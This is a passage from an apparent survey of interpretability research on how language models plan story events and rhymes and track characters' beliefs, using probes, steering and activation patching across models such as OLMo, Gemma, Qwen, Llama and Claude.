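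Three people checked GPT-6 Sol's labels on 30 stories by one of the models, OLMo. They also judged some passages that GPT-6 Sol had not marked as events, without knowing which were which. A majority accepted as events 91.9% of the marked passages, 28.6% of passages about minor actions and 4.9% of plain description. On the events that all three accepted, GPT-6 Sol's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the label, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The people's agreement with one another ranged from 0.55 to 0.59, so the labels are about as reliable as human ones, at least for OLMo's stories.

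The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They scored each probe by average precision, which measures how well it ranks cases that have a label above cases that don't. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a probe that rates every case equally scores the fraction of cases that have the label. The table gives scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels. The embeddings come from a Google model and each contain 3,072 numbers.

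| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Embedding of the whole text so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average of embeddings of its parts | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
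| Length of the text so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Same score for every case | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The hidden states did best in all four models, but a predictor given only the length of the story so far achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of their gain over a constant score. Different kinds of events evidently tend to come at different points in these stories.

### What a reader could have guessed

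The comparison with the text matters even more for events further ahead. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the hidden states' gain over a constant score, and the second is their gain over the better of the two main text predictors (the embedding of the whole text and the average over its parts).

| Events ahead | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.229 / 0.090 | 0.213 / 0.041 | 0.282 / 0.081 | 0.190 / 0.081 |
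| 2 | 0.141 / 0.027 | 0.158 / 0.016 | 0.215 / 0.012 | 0.112 / 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.120 / 0.027 | 0.139 / 0.008 | 0.181 / −0.014 | 0.091 / −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.094 / 0.026 | 0.102 / −0.017 | 0.160 / −0.022 | 0.075 / −0.019 |

Every gain over a constant score in this table is statistically significant. But the hidden states beat both main text predictors significantly only for the next event, and by the fourth event, a text predictor did slightly better in three of the four models. The gains over a constant score alone therefore don't show that the models hold information about the next four events, which make up about a third of an average story.

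The embedding model didn't write these stories, so it can't have planned their later events and can predict them only as a reader would. If Mary has lost Tom's ball and hidden the fact, any reader will expect something to happen between them. Most of the information about distant events in the hidden states could be this sort of expectation.

This doesn't prove that the models lack longer plans. Two predictors can get the same score from different information, and Jung and colleagues didn't test whether adding the hidden states to the text embeddings improves prediction over the embeddings alone, as conditional probing would. The labels are also coarse. If a model's hidden states encoded that Tom would forgive Mary, the labels would capture only that a social event and perhaps a change of heart were coming. The software also picked each token partly at random, so a loose plan could easily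 be lost before the fourth event, which would lower the probes' scores.

The hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event isn't clear evidence of a plan either. Events were on average 344 characters apart, so a hidden state that predicts the next sentence or two would often reveal what kind of event was coming. The text predictors may also miss information that is in the text. For three of the models, an embedding of only the last three sentences did better than either of the two main text predictors, which suggests that embedding the whole text blurs its most recent part. A fairer comparison would use a second story-writing model that reads the story but doesn't write it. If its hidden states predicted OLMo's next event as well as OLMo's own do, the advantage would come from processing the text well rather than from having written it.

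### Steering the kind of event

Jung and colleagues then tried to change what OLMo writes. They took the direction that their probe used to predict whether the next event is social, and added it to one layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and at every token afterwards. In other runs they subtracted it. They generated 100 stories in each condition and used the same random seeds across conditions.

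At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. The average number of social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6 with the direction added and fell to 1.4 with it subtracted. A random direction of the same size also lowered the share, by 7 points, so part of the 24-point drop probably comes from disturbing the model in any direction. At the highest strength, the share rose by 26 points or fell by 33, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no events. Steering also changed the shares of the other labels. For example, adding the direction at the second-highest strength lowered the share of events in the outside world by 10 points.

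Gemma didn't respond the same way, although its social events were about as easy to predict (0.673, against 0.679 in OLMo). In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories broke down, including every steered story at the two highest strengths. Gemma may not use this direction when it writes, or the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer or in the wrong way.

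Even OLMo's result doesn't meet the conditions for planning. Pushing the model in the same direction at every token changes the content of the whole story, rather like changing the request to "Write a long story about relationships". Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event normally determines the next event. They also didn't test whether steering makes OLMo prepare for a social event before it happens.

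### A fox that nobody planned

Hanna and Ameisen tested the first condition directly in a smaller experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B at nearly every layer. Dong and colleagues had earlier treated the success of similar probes on prompts as evidence of planning.

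The researchers then replaced the hidden states at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one. It switched in less than 10% of cases and usually kept the original animal.

The choice of animal may depend on the first sentence, which was still available to the model after the swap. In that case, the probe detected a clue to the animal rather than a decision about it. The second condition probably fails too. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before anything in it had determined that the animal would be a fox.

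### Claude and the rabbit

Events are hard to test because they can begin almost anywhere and take many forms. Rhymes are much easier to test because a researcher knows roughly where the rhyme will come, can check it against a pronouncing dictionary, and can examine the few words before it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

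These features appear to meet both conditions. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words before the end, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". The researchers could also make the model use an unrelated word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model would normally end its second line with "night", but when they switched on a feature for "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The intervention worked only at the line break.

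Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One of the successes for "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. The inserted words usually spoiled the rhyme, so this part of the experiment tells us more about whether the model can write towards a given word than about how it chooses one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the planning.

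### Where other models keep the rhyme

Other groups have since looked for the same thing in open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning, which resemble the two conditions above. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports the same for several small models. Interventions at the line break left the rhyme unchanged across 8,640 generated lines, but the same interventions changed it when applied just before the model wrote the rhyme.

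Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over first lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", did the same for another sound, such as "-ight", and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the hidden state at a single token steered the model from one rhyme to the other. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

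Altering the hidden state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested. Altering it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. If the first line ends in "wing", the hidden state at that word naturally records its sound, so altering it may only make the model rhyme with a different word, as editing the poem would. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there must be something the model has moved or computed.

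In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information a probe can read at the line break with the information the model uses. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break of a couplet did far better. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, they also did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line.

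The researchers then patched in hidden states from a poem with a different first rhyme. One pair of poems differed only in whether a woman felt "a sudden sense of fright" or "of fear". A successful patch made the model continue the "fright" poem with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often, in per cent, patching every layer at one position redirected the rhyme.

| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
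|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

The rhyme could be decoded at the line break in all three families, but of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3 27B used it there. In that model, patching the last word before the break stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the break itself began to work. Patching the best single layer redirected 63% of rhymes. Most of the effect came through five attention heads, and patching only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break still redirected 57%. Patching through random sets of heads had no effect.

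These rates come from only five pairs of poems, and the rate for the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Even so, the difference from the other models is much too large to be noise. A researcher who used only the probes would have concluded that the largest Llama model stores its next rhyme at the line break, when it instead uses the last word of the first line.

Size doesn't fully explain which models use the line break. Gemma-2 9B does and Llama-3.1 70B doesn't, so training or design must matter too. Ma and Rui's experiment also doesn't establish full planning, even in Gemma-3 27B. The heads may carry only the sound "-ight" to the line break, not a particular word such as "night". Ma and Rui also measured the final rhyme without testing whether the model chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

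### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues tested whether models prepare for a rhyme before they write it. They took the second line of a rhyming pair, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole of the first line, and asked the model to finish it. The model no longer had anything to rhyme with, so if it still supplied a word with the right sound more often than chance, the rest of the line must have made that sound more likely. This happened in all 23 models. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme were completed with that rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines were completed with the old one. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

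Hanna and Ameisen reach a less favourable conclusion about Qwen3, one of the same families. Changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line redirected about 40% of rhymes in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and it also changed words in the middle of the next line. They then removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the altered words hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

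Both tests have weaknesses. In Hanna and Ameisen's, the steering may be strong enough to force the rhyme whatever the line contains, which would hide any preparation. In Maar and colleagues' test, subject matter could help produce the rhyme. First lines that end in "pain" or "rain" are often gloomy, and a gloomy second line may end in one of those words regardless of sound. The steering directions come from averages over such lines, so they may encode some of the mood as well as the rhyme. The two results are compatible if the models write lines that suit a rhyme slightly better than chance but rarely build a whole line around it.

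Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the larger Qwen3 models produce a rhyme. How the second line will end has little influence on how the model begins it. Near the end, features that mark the last few words of a line become active, and these make the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When they switched those features on early, the rhyme came more than two words too soon. Models seem to handle the boxes task similarly, retrieving information only when it is needed.

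The clearest planning in Qwen3 covers a much shorter distance. In the accountant task, the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in middle-sized models that had been getting it wrong. In a similar task, the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb, so their difficulty wasn't in finding the later word.

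"An accountant" may be practically a single expression, in which case producing it takes no foresight. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog", which is harder to treat as a fixed phrase. Their reply seems right, but this is still planning over one or two words. They also steered models towards single words while the models continued sentences from children's stories. Sometimes this produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Even with the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

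Planning ahead is more useful when writing code. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, which improvised its couplet, does plan in some programming problems. One problem was to sort students' marks by the second item in each pair, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed. Even within one program, the model planned some tokens and improvised others.

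### How far a rhyme can stand in for a plot

The first line of a couplet largely determines how the second must end. If the first line ends with "grab it", it already contains the sound that the second line needs, and the model only has to find it in time. Earlier text also settles some parts of a plot. If a witch declares in the first chapter that the prince will die by water, a model can look up the prophecy when it reaches the last chapter. But if a detective story hasn't yet revealed the culprit, the model can't look up the answer in the text.

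The distances are also very different. *Planning or Improvisation?* reports that interventions at the line break strongly affected the next word but had no effect six words later. Probes on models that are reasoning in writing gave similar results. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), hidden states generally contain little information about later steps, and predict more distant steps only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern. A couplet is regular in this way because the rhyme always comes at the end of the line, whereas the pond and the ball have no fixed places in a story.

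A planned rhyme is also easier to find inside a model than a planned event. "Rabbit" is one word, so researchers can look for features that make it more likely. "Mary loses the ball" could be worded in hundreds of ways, many of which would share no important word. Failing to find a plan for an event would therefore be weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find one for a rhyme. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes its own probes for future tokens as inconclusive about long-range planning, even though it used them on a small artificial language.

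In other respects a plot needs planning more than a rhyme does. A model can often find a rhyme at the last moment, but if it chooses the culprit on the last page of a mystery, it can't go back and plant the clues. It can, however, choose a culprit who fits the clues it has already written, and the result may read like a planned mystery even though it was improvised. Such improvisation would explain why models can write acceptable plots without meeting the second condition.

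Training on next-word prediction may put little pressure on models to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of predicting the next word. During this training, the text always continues with the author's words, whatever the model predicted. If a novelist puts a pond in the garden for later use, a model that doesn't foresee that use makes one slightly worse prediction, but the pond is still in the text it continues from. Training that rewards a model for whole stories of its own should put more pressure on it to plan, because it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

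The size trend also makes it risky to generalise from these experiments to the best current models. The couplet studies examined models from 2024 and 2025, most fairly small, and forward planning in Qwen3 was still improving at 14 billion parameters. Larger models might well plan further ahead. They may also need to do less of this planning in their hidden states, because many can write notes before they answer, an option Jung and colleagues switched off for Qwen and Gemma. A model that first writes an outline in which the ball falls into the pond can look back at the outline for the pond, just as Qwen3 looks back for its rhyme.

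## Swapping internal states to find how models track characters' beliefs

To say where Tom will look for the ball, a model has to distinguish the garden, where the ball is, from the kitchen, where Tom thinks it is. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, whose probes on two small models decoded the protagonist's belief and the reader's knowledge separately. Activation patching can go further than probing by tracing how a model arrives at an answer about Tom.

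### Patching a pronoun

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if the last word is changed to "available", "he" refers to George. Readers work this out from knowledge about phone calls that the sentence doesn't state. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models build an "implicit situation model" from such knowledge.

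They prepared 200 pairs of sentences like these, hid the pronoun and had models fill the gap. The best open model, ALBERT, is a relative of BERT that also uses context from both directions. It picked the right name in both sentences of a pair 31.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for people. The main patching results come from 58 pairs that ALBERT got right.

For each pair, the researchers ran ALBERT on both sentences. They copied the hidden state for one token at one layer from the "available" run into the "successful" run, and let the later layers continue from there. They measured the effect as a ratio of odds:

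E = [P(Paul) / P(George)] before the patch ÷ [P(Paul) / P(George)] after it.

If E is 1, the patch did nothing. The larger E is, the more the original hidden state was pushing the model towards Paul.

In the earliest of ALBERT's 12 layers, patching the last word switched the answer. That effect began to fade around layer 9. Patches began to work at the hidden pronoun in layer 6, at other parts of the sentence in layer 7 (such as "tried to call" and the comma in the phone call sentence), and at the two names in layer 9. So information from "successful" spread through the sentence before it reached the names. Of ALBERT's 64 attention heads, 23 had a significant effect at some point.

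In one control, replacing "available" with a synonym such as "accessible" had no significant effect, so the patches' effect wasn't just due to a change of word. A second control used the sentence "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", with the last word hidden, so that grammar alone determined the answer. The information then went more directly from the verb to the gap. ALBERT seems to use partly different routes for grammar and for knowledge about situations.

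Yamakoshi and colleagues doubt whether this amounts to a real situation model. A model could guess that something that "was tasty" is a pie and not a boat without using the rest of the sentence. They tested the simplest version of this shortcut, which compares the context-free vectors of the last word and each name. It gave the right answer for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved.

Another problem is that every patch pushed the model towards the other sentence's answer. Anything that carried the difference between "successful" and "available" would do that, whether or not it was part of a representation of a phone call. The experiment shows where the information travels in the model, but reveals little about what the information is. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) has since used similar patches to find attention heads that select singular and plural pronouns in a newer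 model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Comparing a model with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test what a hidden state contains. It has four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm that would solve the task, and name each of its intermediate results.
2. Propose which hidden states, at which tokens and layers, hold each intermediate result.
3. Take two stories, an original and a counterfactual. Run the algorithm on the original, but replace one intermediate result with its value from the counterfactual, and note the answer.
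4. Patch the matching hidden state in the model, and check whether the model gives the same answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of story pairs on which the two answers agree. The algorithm's answer in step 3 may be wrong for both stories, and such answers are often the most useful.

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues applied this method to stories about two people in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one of them believes is in one of the containers, and instructed it to answer "unknown" if that person can't know.

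The researchers tried 15 models on two versions of the task, one of which also states who can see whom. Only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% on both. The main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

The proposed algorithm first gives every character, container and drink a label, called an ordering ID, that marks its place among others of its kind. For example, Bob is the first character and Carla the second, while beer is the first drink and coffee the second.

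The algorithm then performs what they call lookbacks, in which the model copies one label to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention compares the later token with all the earlier ones, finds the address that matches the pointer, and brings the information beside it to the later token.

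Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The algorithm answers it with two lookbacks:

- **Binding lookback.** At the word "coffee", the model has stored "second character, second container" beside the label "second drink". The question supplies the pointer "second character, second container", which matches and retrieves "second drink".
- **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the label on the word "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

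### Coffee, tea and beer

The answer lookback makes an odd prediction. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the people and containers and changes the drinks.

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Bob fills the bottle with another drink |
| What Carla believes is in the cup | coffee | tea |
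| Label of the answer | second drink | first drink |

The researchers patched the hidden state at the final token, just before the model answers, from the counterfactual into the original. If this state already holds the answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds only the label "first drink", the later layers should retrieve the first drink from the original story, and the model should output "beer".

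Both outcomes occurred, at different layers. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model first represents the label, then replaces it with the drink itself somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

"Tea" is weak evidence for the algorithm, because any hidden state that carries the answer would produce it. "Beer" is much stronger evidence because the patch can't have copied it from the counterfactual, where it doesn't appear, and it is the wrong answer to the question about the original story. The most likely explanation is that the patch carried something like "the first one" and later layers applied it to the drinks in the original.

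This reasoning has a gap because the original story has only two drinks. A patch that merely made "coffee" a less likely answer might also lead the model to output "beer". Prakash and colleagues largely closed this gap by repeating the experiments on Qwen with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and they report the same mechanism.

### Finding the other steps

To test the binding lookback, the researchers reversed the order of a story's two sentences without changing the words. They then gave "beer" its hidden state from the version where it came second, and "coffee" its hidden state from the version where it came first. This swapped the drinks' labels without changing the drinks themselves, and the model answered with the other drink. The swap worked best between layers 33 and 38.

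Each label on a character or container supplies both the address and the pointer, so changing a label should change both copies together. The copies would still match, and the answer should stay the same. The answer did stay the same, but it switched when the researchers held the hidden states at the drinks fixed so that only the pointer could change. An unchanged answer would mean little by itself, because many patches have no effect, but the switch shows that this patch had changed something the model uses.

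The table gives the layers of Llama-3-70B at which the patches had the predicted effect.

| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of characters and containers | at their own words | 20–34 |
| Those labels, beside the drink's label | at the drink | 33–38 |
| Label of the right drink | at the final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | at the final token | after 56 |

The third lookback deals with who can see whom. When Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup. In these experiments, one character couldn't see the other in the original story but could in the counterfactual. A successful patch would change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

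Patching the sentence about who sees whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the gap between these ranges, neither patch worked alone. According to the lookback account, this is because the model has made both copies of a label for the visibility relation by layer 24, so patching only one leaves a pointer that doesn't match its address. If so, patching both places at once should work throughout the gap, and it did.

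It is less clear what this third lookback retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the results suggested that the lookback retrieves the label of the character being watched, though they describe this as speculation.

As a check, the researchers repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. They couldn't repeat all of them because BigToM's stories don't allow all the necessary edits. In one case, a patch changed the answer from almond milk to oat milk, the other option in the original story. The layers were similar too. The label of the right answer was at the final token between layers 33 and 51, and the answer itself after layer 59.

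They also found that the model encodes the labels differently in the two collections, although it seems to use the same procedure in both. Patching can replace just part of a hidden state, such as the few directions that carry a label, and different directions worked for the restaurant stories and for BigToM. A probe trained to read these labels in one kind of story might therefore fail on another.

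### Twenty people and their favourite foods

Labels such as "first" and "second" work well in a story with two people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested what happens with more. Their texts list up to 20 facts such as who loves which food, and their patches distinguish three ways to find the answer. Here is a short version:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
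- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers patched the final token's hidden state from the counterfactual into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the patch might carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| "The second in the list" | jam |
| "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| "Find the word 'pie'" | pie |

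The model used all three mechanisms. With 20 people, position alone determined the answer only for those near the beginning or end of the list. For people in the middle, position accounted for about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were near misses, such as the food of the next person on the list. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there.

The patch could have produced "pie" by copying the answer itself. To check, the researchers changed the counterfactual's answer to "cod", a word that wasn't in the original. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model output "cod", so the patch must have carried a pointer that now had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model output "cod".

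They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the model's score for the i-th answer:

Yᵢ = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on position p that widens for positions in the middle of the list. The square brackets equal 1 for the answer paired with the correct name (l) or the answer the pointer specifies (r), and 0 otherwise. In Gemma-2-2B, the formula's probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. An algorithm that used only exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability (0.50). The same mixture appeared in nine models from three families.

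The ordering labels that Prakash and colleagues found are real, but they are only part of how models connect characters to facts. The separate records that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the current and previous characters may be another part. Training also affects which method a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that its text-only models relied on position, while those also trained on images matched items by content.

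### Photographs, paintings and Python

Some recent experiments test whether any of these mechanisms are specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three kinds of outdated record. In the belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and Bob then moves it to another, either while she watches or after she has gone. In the photograph stories, somebody photographs the truck before or after the move. In the third kind, a Python program either copies a list or gives it a second name, then changes the original, so that only a copy keeps the old value.

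They patched each of the 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in turn. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the record was out of date. A later group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads detected outdated records in all three tasks, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

Steering gave a similar result. A direction computed from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 points on the model's raw scores, slightly more than the direction computed from the belief stories (20.9). The Python direction shifted them by 15.6. But on Python programs, the belief direction had only 36% of the Python direction's effect, so the tasks overlap only partly.

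Sahin and colleagues see their account as compatible with lookbacks. The earlier heads would signal whether to use the old value or the current one, and a lookback would fetch that value. They acknowledge that they may have missed circuits specific to beliefs. Their evidence comes from two models and three story templates, and each template has only one old value and one new one.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. In their texts, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. At the colour word, they found a small part of the hidden state that controls which colour the model reports. When they trained this part to control answers about Anna's belief, it controlled answers about reality nearly as well (89% to 95% of its own range).

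A different component, at the end of the question, separates belief from reality. The researchers copied it from a text about another character's belief, involving a different object and colour. In every case, the model then switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the other text's colour. By the same reasoning as for "beer", the patch must have determined which of the cup's colours the model used, since it didn't bring its own colour along.

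This success is less surprising than it would be for a whole hidden state chosen in advance, because the software had searched for the components with the largest effect. But removing the belief component from an otherwise normal run of OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

A probe would have been misleading. At the colour word, it could classify the colour as believed or real with 100% accuracy, even though the part of the internal state that controls the answer there does not distinguish the two.

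*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper by the same researchers (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the idea to paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. In three small models, a component trained on hypothetical situations also controlled most answers about the others, and belief did not stand out from the rest.

### Is an ordering label a belief?

By Harding's criteria, an ordering label is a representation. It carries information about which drink is the answer, the model uses that information, and the label can be wrong, as it is when a patch makes the model answer "beer". But it represents a position in the text, such as "second drink", rather than Carla's mind or even coffee. Later layers use it as an index to find the drink.

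The whole procedure, which connects a character with what that character did and could see, is a better candidate for a representation of belief. Patching the model's internal states at the visibility sentence changes its answer about the other person's drink from "unknown" to the correct one. A structural correspondence requires this kind of dependence, because characters' beliefs in the story also depend on what they can see.

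However, the restaurant stories test only a small part of this. Each person fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so everyone either knows what a container holds or doesn't know. No one has a false belief like Tom's about the ball. The evidence about false beliefs comes from the smaller set of experiments on BigToM and from the food truck stories.

A belief should also have consequences, as when Tom looks in the kitchen because he believes the ball is there. Sahin and colleagues asked where Alice would go to find the truck, so the heads they found contribute to a prediction about what she will do. But changing a fact in a model's answers may not change what follows from it. In one of the companion paper's experiments, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. When Steele and colleagues altered the component that controls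 the colour in Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the colour changed every time, but the person who received the object never changed. In another model, the recipient changed about half the time. If a model represented Tom's belief this way, an edit could change its answer about where Tom thinks the ball is to the garden, while it still predicted that he would look in the kitchen.

### Retrieval on demand

All these results suggest that models leave facts where the text mentions them and combine them when a question requires it, which is often called retrieval on demand. Tang and colleagues came to a similar view of the boxes task, where they found no sign of "cumulative world building". In further evidence from the companion paper, when a text mentioned an object again, probes decoded its own colours only 7 to 9 points better than those of another object in the story. This difference was gone after about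 16 sentences of filler.

The model retrieves information on demand, but it does some of the processing before the question arrives. In the restaurant stories, it has already connected Carla, the cup and the coffee by the end of the sentence about her, and that connection is available for any later question. The model doesn't seem to keep a running list of what each character believes.

Even that is uncertain, because in the restaurant stories the question comes straight after the sentences about who can see whom, so there are no later story tokens at which the model could have updated its representation of Bob's beliefs. If the story continued for a page and Bob acted on what he had seen, computing his beliefs before the question would help the model predict his actions.

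A human reader's situation model is usually thought to be more than this. But people can't access every earlier word at once, as a language model can, so they have a greater need to keep a summary in memory.

### From restaurant stories to novels

Restricting the analysis to correctly answered cases removed few of them, since Llama-3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly without the visibility sentences and 92% with them. The restriction matters more for the pronoun study, which analysed fewer than a third of its pairs. Because of this restriction, neither study's results explain the models' mistakes. The choice of models is also selective, since 12 of the 15 candidates couldn't do the restaurant task reliably.

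The stories themselves are a bigger obstacle. When a story had three characters, fewer than most chapters of a novel, and described who could see whom, none of the three models could consistently work out who knew what. Sahin and colleagues cite results by Sclar and colleagues, who used software to search for difficult combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. On those stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. Because the stories were selected to be hard and both models date from 2024, these figures don't measure what current models can do. But they do show that a model's procedure for simple stories can break down on more complicated ones.

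Length is also a problem. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread their list of facts over 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. A novel is at least several times longer. But their texts state each fact only once. A novel may mention its heroine hundreds of times, and each mention gives the model another chance to gather what the text has said about her.

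It is also unclear what an ordering label would refer to in a novel, where Carla might be the second character in the book, the first in the chapter and the fourth in the scene. Novelists also rarely state who can observe whom. They write that Carla had her back to the door and leave the reader to infer that she didn't see Bob come in. Beliefs change more than once, as when someone sees the ball in the garden and then hears, wrongly, that it is back in the kitchen. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested such sequences. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies what happens when two boxes exchange contents, but it too is limited to a single exchange and leaves more naturalistic stories to future work.

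The best current models answer questions about a chapter of fiction almost perfectly, so they must have some way of dealing with all this. It could be a more elaborate set of lookbacks or something quite different. Outside researchers can't patch the hidden states of closed models, so most of these experiments use smaller, older open models.

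## Removing the components that respond to stories

Patching can trace a single fact, such as which drink is in Carla's cup, but the researcher has to choose that fact in advance. A broader approach is to find the parts of a model that respond to stories in general, switch them off, and see what the model can no longer do. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe their work as the first to study storytelling by examining a model's internal mechanisms.

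### Scoring how storylike a passage is

The experiment needed texts that range from not at all storylike to very storylike. Piper and Bagga (2025), in *NarraDetect*, had collected about 13,500 passages of five sentences each from 18 genres. Eleven of the genres are narrative, such as fables, novels and memoirs. The other seven include contracts, book reviews and US Supreme Court decisions. Three literature students rated 394 of the passages from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

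- **Agency:** how prominent a few distinct agents are, and how actively they experience the events.
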